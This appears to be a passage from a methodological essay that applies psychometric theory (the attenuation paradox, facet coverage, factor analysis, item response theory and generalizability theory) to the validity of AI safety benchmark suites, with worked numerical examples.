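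Spreading item difficulties matters much less when the items are noisy. *Variation in Test Validity with Variation in the Distribution of Item Difficulties* (Brogden, 1946) found that for homogeneous tests of conventional length, validity hardly changed with the spread of difficulties, provided the spread was symmetrical. Reliability changed more. *The Relation of the Reliability of Multiple-Choice Tests to the Distribution* (Lord, 1952) found that reliability is highest when difficulties vary least. A developer who keeps whichever prompts raise alpha will therefore tend to remove the very easy and very hard ones. This gains little if the prompts are noisy and does harm if they are precise.

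Equal difficulty can also be the right choice. Lord showed that when items are equally related to the trait, a test best separates people at a given level if half the people at that level pass each item. An examiner awarding one scholarship among 100 candidates should therefore use questions that the two strongest would each answer correctly about half the time. Similarly, a developer who only needs to know whether a model clears a fixed safety threshold could pitch every prompt at that threshold. Ranking dozens of models on a public leaderboard requires a wider range of difficulty.

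### When refusal prompts might show the paradox

These psychometricians wrote about exams, so applying their results to safety benchmarks is an inference. Greater consistency would make a set of refusal prompts less valid if evaluators scored it pass/fail, the prompts were about equally difficult, and each measured the trait very precisely. For 20 prompts, each passed by half the models, "very precisely" means a correlation between prompts above about 0.38. The loss of validity would matter mainly to people who use the scores to rank models by degree of safety.

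A varied pool of models makes this more likely, as in Linacre's simulation. In the model above, b depends on how much the trait varies across models compared with the noise on each prompt. If the two have the same standard deviation, b is 0.71, and 20 prompts of 50% difficulty give an alpha of 0.91 and a validity of 0.93. If an evaluator keeps the same prompts but adds very safe and very unsafe models until the trait's standard deviation is three times that of the noise, b rises to 0.95 and alpha to 0.98, but validity falls to 0.89.

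When prompts are easy, validity starts to fall at a lower alpha. If 90% of models pass each of 20 prompts, validity peaks at only 0.78, when alpha is about 0.82. It drops to 0.71 when alpha reaches 0.96, and to 0.58 when the prompts are perfectly correlated. An evaluator who raised alpha from 0.82 to 0.96 would probably think the benchmark had improved. Rescaling the scores could recover part of the lost validity, but it could not separate the many models with perfect scores.

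A high correlation between prompts doesn't by itself show that the paradox is present, though. In the derivation, prompts correlate highly because each one measures the trait precisely. Twenty rewordings of one phishing request might correlate highly because they share quirks, even though each is only a weak sign of a general tendency to refuse. If b is 0.5 and the rewordings always give the same result, all 20 together have the same validity as a single prompt, 0.40. Varying their difficulty would help less than writing prompts on other topics.

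The paradox is also distinct from the loss of validity that comes from narrow content. Tucker's calculation assumes that every item measures the same single trait, so no facet is missing. *To Check or Not to Check?*, a comment on a checklist for analysing questionnaires, uses similar language for a broader problem, a "reliability–validity paradox" that often arises when a test has several facets. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, also warned that "high internal consistency may lower validity", and held that high correlations between items support validity only if the theory of the trait predicts them.

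In *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017) took ten questions from a depression questionnaire that 242 patients had answered, and chose five of them in two ways. One method maximized alpha and the other maximized the correlation with a clinical diagnosis. Only one question appeared in both sets. The set that best predicted the diagnosis included the question most weakly related to the other nine, which a developer aiming for a high alpha would have dropped first.

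## How much is lost when a consistent suite covers only part of safety?

Validity here means the correlation between scores and the construct, as in Tucker's and Lord's work. The attenuation paradox can lower validity even when every prompt measures the right trait. A suite that leaves out whole facets of safety loses validity in a simpler way, and the loss is easy to calculate.

### Five facets

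Suppose that safety is the average of five equally weighted facets: refusing dangerous requests, resisting planted instructions, treating social groups fairly, protecting private data, and reporting truthfully on completed work. Any two facets have an assumed correlation of 0.3 across models. If a suite tests some of the facets perfectly and ignores the rest, how closely can its scores follow safety as a whole?

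Give each facet a variance of 1. The average of m facets then has a variance of

(1 + (m − 1) × 0.3) / m

which is 0.44 for all five. Each facet's covariance with the five-facet average is also 0.44, because the facet has a covariance of 1 with itself and 0.3 with each of the other four, and (1 + 4 × 0.3) / 5 = 0.44. An average of any m facets has this same covariance with the whole. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the highest validity the suite can reach:

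ceiling = √0.44 / √((1 + (m − 1) × 0.3) / m)

With one facet tested, the ceiling is 0.66. It rises to 0.82 with two facets, 0.91 with three and 0.96 with four. The same calculation works for other correlations:

| Correlation between facets | One tested | Two tested | Three tested | Four tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
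| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

How much is lost with a narrow suite depends mostly on how strongly the tested facets correlate with the untested ones. A refusal suite is a good guide to privacy protection if models that refuse dangerous requests nearly always protect private data too, but not if the two behaviors are unrelated. An evaluator can't tell which is the case from the refusal scores alone, however many models they test.

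Measurement error also lowers validity, multiplying it by √reliability. A one-facet suite with a reliability of 0.98 has a validity of 0.66 × √0.98, which still rounds to 0.66. A suite that covers all five facets with a reliability of only 0.80 has a validity of √0.80, or 0.89. The broad suite's reliability would have to fall to 0.43 before the narrow suite measured overall safety better.

If scores are normally distributed, these figures imply that two runs of the narrow suite put 94% of pairs of models in the same order, but a single run matches the models' real order of safety for only 73% of pairs. Two runs of the broad suite agree on 80% of pairs, and a single run matches the real order on 85%. An evaluator who reruns both suites and compares the leaderboards would conclude that the narrow one is much better.

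### More prompts of the same kind

A developer might hope to make up for missing facets by writing more prompts. Suppose that prompts on the same facet correlate at 0.2. Prompts on different facets then correlate at 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. Leaving aside the distortions of pass/fail scoring, this gives:

| Prompts | Alpha | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 on one facet | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 100 on one facet | 0.96 | 0.65 |
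| 1,000 on one facet | 0.996 | 0.66 |
| 10, two on each of five facets | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 20, four on each of five facets | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| 100, twenty on each of five facets | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Ten prompts spread over five facets measure overall safety better than a thousand prompts on one facet, even though the ten-prompt suite has an alpha of only 0.45, which most psychologists would reject as too low.

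A model's response to a refusal prompt can misrepresent its overall safety for two reasons. One is noise specific to the prompt, such as an odd phrase that one model misreads, which averages out over many prompts. The other is that a model's tendency to refuse differs from its overall safety. This difference is the same for every refusal prompt, so it does not average out. As the number of prompts grows, the total score approaches the model's true tendency to refuse, which correlates with overall safety at 0.66.

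### Facets that conflict

The loss is greater when facets are negatively correlated. A model can get better at refusing harmful requests by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Suppose that safety is the average of two facets, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and that they correlate at −0.7. The average has a variance of (1 + 1 − 1.4) / 4, or 0.15, and its covariance with each facet is (1 − 0.7) / 2, also 0.15. A perfect test of refusal alone therefore has a validity of √0.15, or 0.39. It orders 63% of pairs of models correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

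Testing both facets solves this problem but lowers the reliability figures. If each facet's score has a reliability of 0.90, their average has a reliability of only 0.73, because the true scores largely cancel and the errors don't. The average still has a validity of 0.85, compared with 0.37 for the refusal score alone. An evaluator who treated the two scores as a two-item test would get an alpha of −3.4. Evaluators usually respond to such a figure by dropping the item that doesn't fit, which here would remove half of the construct.

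### Bloated specifics

A suite that tests every facet can also be narrow if most of its prompts test just one. If 80 of its 100 prompts test refusal and five test each of the other four facets, the ceiling in the five-facet model is 0.76, lower than the 0.82 for two facets tested equally. HELM Safety weights its datasets equally, which keeps a large dataset from dominating the score. One facet can still dominate if several datasets test it, and three of the five datasets consist mainly of harmful or provocative requests that a model is supposed to decline.

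Raymond Cattell, a psychologist who helped develop factor analysis, called one result of such imbalance a "bloated specific". Every question has something specific to it. If a test developer asks nearly the same question ten times, what was specific to one question becomes common to ten and appears as a factor in a factor analysis. The factor then looks like a finding about the people taking the test, although the developer created it by repeating a question.

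Personality researchers have produced such factors deliberately. *Maladaptive Variants of Adaptive Traits and Bloated Specific Factors* reports 25 sets of factor analyses in which one narrow facet had far more items than the others. In 23 of them, that facet formed its own factor, separate from the broad trait it belonged to. *Self-pathology, the five-factor model, and bloated specific factors* examined an earlier finding that problems with the sense of self fall outside the five standard personality traits. It used 15 closely related scales of self-pathology and concluded that similar scales can form a separate factor simply because there are enough of them. A suite with fifteen phishing datasets might likewise produce a phishing factor that looks like a separate dimension of safety.

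In *Does item homogeneity indicate internal consistency or item redundancy in psychometric scales?*, Boyle (1991) considers "internal consistency" a misnomer, since a high value may only mean that the developer has rephrased one item several times. "Consistency" sounds like a virtue, and developers would probably be less eager to raise the number if they had to report it as "item redundancy".

In *Constructing Validity*, Clark and Watson (1995) turn this concern into practical advice. They imagine two psychologists who each write a scale of general negative emotion. One uses the words scared, angry, guilty, sad and scornful, and the other uses scared, fearful, anxious, worried and nervous. The second scale will be more reliable because its words are near-synonyms, but the first is a better measure of negative emotion in general. Clark and Watson treat this as part of the attenuation paradox,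 using the term more broadly than Loevinger did.

Their remedy is to aim for a mean correlation between items of 0.15 to 0.50, and to stop trying to raise alpha once it reaches 0.80. They suggest a mean of 0.15 to 0.20 for a broad trait such as extraversion and 0.40 to 0.50 for a narrow one such as talkativeness. They also want nearly all the individual correlations to fall between 0.15 and 0.50.

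By this standard, the 100 prompts spread over five facets would fail as a single scale because their mean correlation is only 0.09, even though their validity is 0.96. Clark and Watson would presumably have the developer split them into five scales of twenty, each with a mean correlation of 0.20. More importantly for safety suites, they advise that the first pool of items, written before any data are collected, be broader than the developer's own idea of the construct, because later analyses can remove weak items but are "powerless to detect content that should have been included but was not".

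### Bandwidth and fidelity

When the number of prompts is limited, a suite that covers more of safety measures each part less accurately. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser described the same trade-off for tests with a fixed testing time in a 1957 book on personnel decisions. They used two terms from communications engineering: bandwidth, the range of things a test covers, and fidelity, how accurately it measures each of them.

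If all 100 prompts in the earlier example test resistance to planted instructions, their total correlates with that facet at 0.98. If the prompts are spread over five facets, the 20 on planted instructions correlate with that facet at 0.91, and the suite's overall average correlates with it at only 0.64. A company choosing a model to read its incoming email should therefore prefer the narrow suite if it has other safeguards for everything else. The broad suite is better for a company that wants one figure for overall safety, because it correlates with overall safety at 0.96, compared with 0.65 or less for the narrow suite.

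Psychologists had a long argument over a similar choice in hiring. Ones and Viswesvaran (1996), in *Bandwidth-fidelity dilemma in personality measurement for personnel selection*, held that broad personality traits may predict job performance better than narrow ones. Paunonen, Rothstein and Jackson (1999), in *Narrow reasoning about the use of broad personality measures for personnel selection*, held that homogeneous measures of single traits are always preferable as predictors.

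Part of the disagreement is about how to use the scores. Overall job performance, like overall safety, is a mixture of many things, so one narrow trait will usually predict it poorly. But several narrow traits, scored and weighted separately, can predict it at least as well as their plain average if there is enough data to estimate the weights.

### Evidence from personality scales

These calculations show what would happen if the assumptions held. Personality research offers some evidence about whether real tests with higher internal consistency are also more valid, because psychologists have given the same questionnaires to many people and compared many scales at once.

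The best-known comparison is by McCrae, Kurtz and colleagues (2011), in *Internal Consistency, Retest Reliability, and Their Implications for Personality Scale Validity*. They studied the 30 facet scales of the NEO inventories, a widely used family of personality questionnaires. They tested whether a scale's internal consistency and its retest reliability, which is the correlation between people's scores on two occasions, predicted three signs of validity: how stable the trait was over longer periods, how heritable it was, and how well people's descriptions of themselves matched others' descriptions of them. Two estimates of retest reliability predicted these criteria across the scales, but none of the three estimates of internal consistency did. McCrae and colleagues concluded that internal consistency is useful for checking data quality but gives little information about a scale's potential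 validity.

The result is suggestive, but the stability criterion favoured retest reliability, because a scale whose scores change at random within weeks can hardly be stable over years. Heritability and agreement between observers are more independent evidence. The comparison was also limited to 30 scales from one family of questionnaires, although McCrae and colleagues thought other inventories showed the same pattern.

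McCrae proposes item-specific variance as the explanation in *A More Nuanced View of Reliability*. If an anxiety scale includes a question about fear of flying, part of the answer reflects general anxiety and part reflects a lasting attitude to aeroplanes. That attitude will recur at the next testing, so it raises retest reliability. But no other question shares it, so it adds nothing to internal consistency, and alpha counts it as error. McCrae found that such facet-level specific variance is stable, visible to other observers and heritable, unlike random error.

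McCrae then distinguishes two ways to define a trait. It can be the intersection of its parts, meaning only what they have in common, or their union, meaning everything they contain. The average of five safety facets is a union. In the model above, 68% of the average's variance comes from what the facets share, and 32% is specific to individual facets.

If safety is the intersection of its five facets, a suite should measure only what they share. A perfect test of one facet correlates with that shared part at 0.55, and a perfect test of all five correlates with it at 0.83. Whichever idea of safety an evaluator uses, a one-facet suite has about two thirds of the validity of a complete one.

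*Internal consistency: reports of its death are premature* (2013), a reply to McCrae and colleagues, points out that many psychologists measure states, such as a patient's mood during therapy, rather than lasting traits. A measure of a changing state should give different results on different occasions, so low retest reliability may be a sign that it works.

The lesson for language models is limited for another reason. *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, a study of a different personality questionnaire, notes that retest reliability assumes people do not repeat their first answers from memory. A language model starts each run afresh, but it repeats itself anyway when its settings make its output predictable, so high retest reliability can't identify the valid benchmarks. The finding that scales with a higher alpha were not more valid still applies.

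### The case for narrow scales

None of this shows that individual benchmarks should be broad. A homogeneous benchmark is useful because people know what its score means. If a model scores 0.60 on a set of planted-instruction attacks, a developer knows what to work on. A score of 0.60 on a mixture of planted instructions, bias and privacy could come from many patterns of failure.

*On the value of homogeneous constructs for construct validation, theory testing*, a clinical psychology paper, makes the theoretical version of this argument. It claims that researchers can best test theories with measures of a single, homogeneous construct, and that broader composites may be useful as descriptions but do not refer to any definable psychological process.

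Narrow scales can also be combined into a broad one. Clark and Watson describe how the psychologist Robert Hogan measured general adjustment. He identified ten content areas, including anxiety, guilt and physical complaints, and wrote a homogeneous set of four to ten items for each. This produced a broad scale made of internally consistent parts. In the facet model, five sets of twenty prompts have the same validity, 0.96, whether the developer calls them one benchmark or five. Reporting five separate scores also lets readers apply their own weights.

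This argument is convincing for narrow benchmarks but weak for narrow suites, because readers can combine only scores that exist. Averaging five consistent benchmarks that all test refusal leaves the ceiling at 0.66, the same as for any one of them.

### Should the parts of safety correlate at all?

The correlation of 0.3 assumed so far between facets of safety is arbitrary. Whether evaluators should expect these facets to correlate depends on how the construct relates to its indicators, the observable measures that people use for it.

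In the usual model, the construct causes the indicators. Anxiety makes people worry, sleep badly and avoid crowds, so the three tend to occur together. Psychologists call such a construct reflective. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, write the model for each indicator y as

y = α + λη + ε

where η is the construct, λ is how strongly it affects the indicator, α is a constant (unrelated to Cronbach's alpha) and ε is error. They point out that factor analysis, item response theory and standard work on reliability all assume this direction of cause and effect.

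For some constructs, called formative, the direction is reversed and the indicators make up the construct. Bollen and Bauldry's example is exposure to stressful events, with indicators such as changing jobs, getting divorced and moving house. Moving house adds to people's exposure rather than resulting from it, and there is no reason to expect people who move to also get divorced. The sociologist Hubert Blalock described the distinction in 1964, and a 1991 paper by Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox made it widely known. Bollen and Lennox argued that the standard rules for choosing indicators, including the rule that they should be internally consistent, do not hold without a stated model of how the indicators relate to the construct.

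A familiar formative measure is the Apgar score, which the anaesthetist Virginia Apgar devised in the early 1950s to assess newborn babies. A doctor or midwife gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, and adds them up. The signs often go together, since a baby short of oxygen tends to be both pale and limp. But Apgar included them because each one matters to the baby's condition, so a poor correlation with skin colour would be no reason to drop heart rate from the score.

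The importance of internal consistency depends on whether safety is reflective or formative. If safety is reflective, its facets should correlate, and a facet that doesn't correlate with the others probably measures something else. Facets are also partly interchangeable, so leaving one out makes the total noisier without changing what it measures. If safety is formative, correlations between facets may be high, zero or negative without counting against the suite, but leaving out a facet changes the construct. *Being Inconsistent About Consistency* applies this distinction to psychological questionnaires and concludes that alpha matters for an anxiety inventory but not for every scale made up of distinct components.

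The same issue affects how to read correlations between AI benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks of the same safety concept often rank models quite differently. Desai, Truong and colleagues suggest that the concepts may have several dimensions. They also caution that their item-response models assume items should agree with each other, and that a benchmark that fails this test is not necessarily invalid.

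Correlations cannot decide which view is right, because the parts of a formative construct may happen to correlate. Stenner, Burdick and Stone argue in *Formative and Reflective Models* that the most important evidence is the causal relationship between a construct and its indicators, and that establishing it requires an intervention. Language model developers can intervene more easily than psychologists can. They could train a model to refuse dangerous requests more often, then check whether it also became better at protecting private data and resisting planted instructions. If the training examples covered only refusal, improvement on all three would suggest a common cause.

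Most plausibly, the reflective model holds within a facet but not across facets. Safety training that teaches a model to refuse scams will lead it to refuse many different scams, so scores on prompts about scams should correlate. Across facets, "safety" looks more like a list of things people want from an AI system, grouped because each failure does harm. Internal consistency would then be a reasonable requirement for each benchmark but irrelevant to the suite as a whole.

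Not all psychometricians accept formative measurement. *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2017), subtitled "A Minority Report", responds to a backlash. Bollen and Bauldry had already distinguished indicators that influence an underlying property from those that a researcher simply adds up with chosen weights. They granted that the weights in such a sum are a matter of convenience and do not describe causes. The average of a safety suite appears to be a sum of this type, so its equal weights express a judgment about what matters, which no statistical analysis can confirm.

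### Averages and worst cases

Averaging is easy to justify for a reflective construct because each facet is a noisy indicator of the same property. The noise partly cancels, and moderate changes in the weights make little difference. For a formative construct, averaging lets success on one facet offset failure on another. A model that scores 0.90 on all five facets has the same average as one that scores 1.00 on four and 0.50 on planted instructions.

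Whether that is acceptable depends on where the danger comes from. If requests arrive in fixed proportions and all failures do equal harm, an average weighted by those proportions gives the expected rate of harm. Over-refusal fits this description fairly well, since it inconveniences ordinary users in proportion to how often they ask borderline questions. But an attacker can choose which facet to exploit by trying several approaches and using the one that works. Against such an attacker, the second model is much less safe than the first, and its lowest score describes the risk better than its average.

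A worst-case rule, which scores each model by its lowest dataset score, makes differences between models look much larger. In the HELM Safety results for six models, GPT-5 leads Grok-4 by 0.14 on the average score but by 0.57 on the lowest.

In the five-facet model, a perfect average of all five facets correlates at only 0.85 with an AI model's score on its weakest facet. Averaging complete results therefore loses more for a reader who cares about the weakest facet than omitting two facets does for a reader who wants the average, since that correlation can still reach 0.91. Incomplete coverage also loses more information about the weakest facet than about the average. A perfect test of one facet correlates at 0.56 with the lowest of the five scores and at 0.66 with their average.

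Rating a model by its lowest facet score has its own problems. The lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low, because it is often one that measurement error has pushed down. If a model's true score is 0.90 on each of five facets and the error has a standard deviation of 0.03, the lowest observed score will average about 0.87. With twenty facets it will average about 0.84, so adding facets to a suite would make every model look worse. Using the lowest score also makes sense only if equal scores mean roughly equal danger, and a score of 0.90 may be tolerable on questions about social stereotypes but alarming on requests for nerve agents.

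## How can redundancy be found in a table of scores?

The losses calculated so far assume correlations, such as 0.3 between any two facets of safety. Evaluators of a real suite have to estimate the correlations from a table of models' scores on benchmarks or items. The methods they borrow are mostly decades old, and psychologists developed them for tests with far more people than questions, whereas AI benchmarks usually have more questions than models.

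### Eigenvalues

Take a suite of four benchmarks. A, B and C test refusal of harmful requests in slightly different ways, and D tests resistance to planted instructions. Their correlations across models are:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The overlap is obvious in a table this small. But 30 benchmarks have 435 pairwise correlations and 400 items have 79,800, so evaluators summarize the correlation matrix using its eigenvalues.

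The first eigenvalue is the variance of the weighted sum of benchmarks that spreads the models out the most, when each benchmark's scores are scaled to a variance of 1 and the squared weights add up to 1. Here that sum weights A, B and C equally and ignores D. Its variance is (3 + 6 × 0.9) / 3 = 2.8, and the sum itself is the first principal component. The second eigenvalue is the largest variance among sums that do not correlate with the first one, which is 1, from D alone. The last two eigenvalues come from the differences among A, B and C, and are only 0.1 each because the three benchmarks hardly differ. Eigenvalues always add up to the number of benchmarks, so the first two account for 3.8 out of 4, or 95% of the variance.

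Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, condense the eigenvalues into a single figure:

effective dimensionality = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of their squares)

The effective dimensionality would be 4 for four unrelated benchmarks and 1 for four perfectly correlated ones. In the example, it is 4² / (2.8² + 1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 1.8, which is below 2 mainly because the two large eigenvalues are unequal.

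The suite's alpha is 0.77, above the usual cutoff of 0.70, but its plain average correlates at 0.91 with each refusal benchmark and at only 0.33 with D. Dropping B and C would give a better balance, since the average of A and D correlates at 0.71 with both. Sha and Zhao prove that no positively weighted average of two benchmarks can correlate with both at more than √((1 + r)/2), where r is the correlation between them. For uncorrelated benchmarks, this limit is 0.71.

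### Factor analysis

Principal components describe all the variance in the scores, including error. Factor analysis is meant to explain only the variance that benchmarks share. It models each score as a loading times a common factor, plus a part unique to that benchmark. With one factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. In the example, a factor with loadings of 0.95 on A, B and C and 0 on D reproduces the whole correlation matrix.

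The suite therefore has one common factor, although its effective dimensionality is 1.8. All of D's variance counts as unique because D shares none of it with the other benchmarks. D may be pure noise, or it may be the suite's only good measure of resistance to planted instructions. The correlations can't distinguish these possibilities, but running D again could, because noise would not rank the models the same way twice.

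With real data it is harder to decide how many factors to keep, because unrelated columns also correlate by chance. In parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, the evaluator generates many random tables of the same size and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the average random eigenvalue of the same rank. For 100 models and four unrelated benchmarks, the random eigenvalues average roughly 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8. The example's first eigenvalue of 2.8 is far above 1.2, but its second is below 1.1, so parallel analysis also keeps one factor. Chance has a much larger effect when the columns are items. Stewart and colleagues built a table from HarmBench with 81 models and 398 items, and a random table of that size has a first eigenvalue of about 10.

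When there are several factors, the data do not determine their axes. Consider two refusal benchmarks that correlate at 0.8 and two privacy benchmarks that also correlate at 0.8, with correlations of 0.3 between refusal and privacy. Two different sets of loadings fit equally well:

| | General factor | Contrast factor | Refusal factor | Privacy factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both refusal benchmarks | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0 |
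| Both privacy benchmarks | 0.74 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.89 |

In the first solution, every benchmark reflects a general factor, and an uncorrelated second factor separates refusal from privacy. In the second, refusal and privacy are distinct factors that correlate at 0.38. Evaluators convert one solution into the other by rotating the axes, usually until each benchmark loads mainly on one factor. A varimax rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while an oblimin rotation lets them correlate. One evaluator could present these data as evidence of a general safety factor and another as evidence of two facets, because both solutions fit the correlations equally well.

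Deciding what a factor represents takes further judgment. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analysed a benchmark of simple deductions about which animals are afraid of which. The items fell into three clusters by correct answer (sheep, mouse, cat or wolf) rather than by kind of reasoning. The models apparently differed in which animal they tended to name.

Fit indices show how well a chosen set of factors accounts for the correlations. The two most common start from χ², which measures the discrepancy between the observed correlations and those that the factors imply, and from the degrees of freedom, df, which is the number of correlations minus the number of values the evaluator had to estimate. If the factor model is right, χ² averages about df. For N language models,

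RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1)))

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

where the zeros mark a baseline in which nothing correlates. RMSEA, the root mean square error of approximation, measures misfit per degree of freedom, and researchers usually regard values above 0.10 as poor. CFI, the comparative fit index, is the share of the baseline's misfit that the factors remove, and the usual standard is 0.95. For example, one factor for eight benchmarks and 134 models leaves 20 degrees of freedom. If χ² is 60, and the baseline has a χ² of 600 with 28 degrees of freedom, RMSEA is 0.12 and CFI is 0.93, so one factor is not enough by either standard.

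A good fit is only limited evidence for a factor model. A one-factor model fits the four-benchmark example perfectly (RMSEA = 0, CFI = 1), even though D is unrelated to the factor. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) randomly shuffled the items of a public leaderboard among its benchmarks and found that flexible factor models could still fit well.

### Item response theory

Item response theory works at the level of single prompts. Its two-parameter logistic model gives the probability that a language model passes an item as

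P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the language model's level on the trait. The item's difficulty, b, is the level at which a model has an even chance of passing. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises around b. If a is 2, a model half a unit above b passes with probability 0.73, and a model half a unit below passes with probability 0.27. If a is 0.5, the probabilities are 0.56 and 0.44, so the item hardly separates the two models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted this item response model to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models, counting as a pass whichever response the benchmark rewards.

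An item adds a² × P × (1 − P) of information about a model's level, where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's probability of answering correctly. When the model's level equals the item's difficulty, an item with a discrimination of 2 provides 1 unit of information and an item with a discrimination of 0.5 provides 0.06, so it takes 16 of the weaker items to match one of the stronger. For a model three units above the difficulty, even the stronger item provides only 0.01. A saturated benchmark is one whose items all have difficulties far below the levels of the models being tested.

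Information adds up across items only if they are locally independent, which means that among models at the same trait level, passing one item is unrelated to passing another. Suppose that models at some level each have a 0.7 chance of refusing either of two phishing requests. If the requests are locally independent, 49% of these models will refuse both, but if the second is a rewording of the first and always gets the same response, 70% will. An evaluator who ignores this local dependence and includes ten such copies will count the same evidence ten times and report a standard error about three times too small. Copies also tend to get high discriminations, because they pull the estimated trait towards whatever they share, so choosing items by discrimination alone can favour redundant ones.

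Evaluators can look for local dependence by checking whether items still correlate after the statistical model has accounted for the trait. Hardy and colleagues found such correlations in the leaderboard under all six factor structures they tried. One remedy is to give each language model a level on several traits instead of one. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the HarmBench responses and compared how well versions of the statistical model with one to ten traits predicted them. Hiding responses is useful because adding traits always improves the fit to the responses used for estimation.

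### Same trait, different method

Two benchmarks may correlate because they measure the same trait or because they use the same method. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to separate these explanations, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and compares all the correlations. An invented example has a judge model and a fixed rule score both refusal and privacy protection:

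| | Refusal, judge | Privacy, judge | Refusal, rule | Privacy, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, judge | 1 | | | |
| Privacy, judge | 0.70 | 1 | | |
| Refusal, rule | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1 | |
| Privacy, rule | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |

The convergent evidence consists of the correlations between two methods for the same trait, 0.45 for refusal and 0.40 for privacy. Both are well above zero, as they should be. For discriminant evidence, these correlations should also exceed those between different traits. They exceed the 0.25 found when both trait and method differ, but not the 0.70 and 0.60 found when one method scores both traits. In this example, the scores depend more on the scoring method than on the trait being tested. An evaluator who had only the judge's scores would see a correlation of 0.70 and might drop one benchmark as redundant.

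Existing safety data rarely allow this check, because most benchmarks come with a single scoring method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored each of their eight benchmarks with its prescribed method. AdvBench and Health-ORSC formed a factor that the researchers named "contextual harm". These are also the only two benchmarks scored by string matching, so the factor might partly reflect the scoring method. Rescoring both sets of responses with a judge model would help show whether it does.

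### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, replaces the single error term of classical test theory with several. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from models, items, benchmarks, scorers and their interactions. An interaction between models and benchmarks, for example, means that different benchmarks favour different models. The hardness of a benchmark and the strictness of a scorer do not affect rankings if every model faces the same ones, but the interactions do. Invented values for a safety suite might be:

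| Source of variance | Size |
|---|---|
| Differences between models | 0.04 |
| Model × benchmark | 0.03 |
| Model × scorer | 0.01 |
| Model × item, with remaining error | 0.15 |

The generalizability coefficient, which serves as the reliability coefficient, is the variance between models divided by the sum of that variance and three interaction terms. Each interaction term is the interaction's variance divided by the number of benchmarks, scorers or items the suite averages over. With five benchmarks of 80 items each and one scorer, the coefficient is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.03/5 + 0.01/1 + 0.15/400) = 0.71. Doubling the number of items leaves it at 0.71. Spreading the original 400 items over ten benchmarks raises it to 0.75, and adding a second scorer to the original suite raises it to 0.78.

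The model-by-benchmark variance also shows how redundant the benchmarks are. If it were near zero, the benchmarks would all rank the models alike, apart from noise. With the values above, two benchmarks that share a scorer would correlate at 0.61, and two with separate scorers at 0.49.

An evaluator can separate two sources of variance only if they are crossed, meaning that the data include different combinations of the two. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) estimated how much of the variance in AI coding agents' ability came from the language model and how much from the scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and retries. Across 166 runs, scaffolds appeared to account for 38% of the variance, but 93 of the 111 models had run in only one scaffold, so the two effects could hardly be separated. Among the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds were crossed, the scaffold share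 was 14%, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Similarly, if every benchmark in a safety suite has its own judge, an evaluator can't separate the effects of the benchmarks from those of the judges.

### Few models, many of them related

Human tests often have thousands of takers, but the HarmBench table has only 81 models and nearly five times as many items. With so few models, estimates of discrimination are the least reliable. If an item happens to split the models perfectly, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by dividing their models into two halves and picking the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half. These items kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half. They kept 68% when the researchers added prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values.

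Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied the problem more broadly. They took item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated responses from known values, and ran four estimation tools across 18,000 conditions. Classical tools could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. Faster tools handled them but could give unreliable item properties and rankings when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. Bulut reports their finding that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item properties well, and follows their advice to simulate data from one's own fitted model and check that the analysis recovers the known values. Evaluators of safety suites could do the same with little extra work, since it requires no new model responses.

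The number of models also overstates how much independent evidence there is. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, which reduced to 869 distinct models and only 50 combinations of family and size. A correlation of 0.2 is more than six standard errors from zero with 1,000 independent models, but only 1.4 with 50. The effective number is probably in between. Standard parallel analysis does not account for related models. Its random tables contain independent models, so their eigenvalues set too low a threshold when many of the real models are closely related, and the evaluator may keep too many factors.

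### Pass/fail scores

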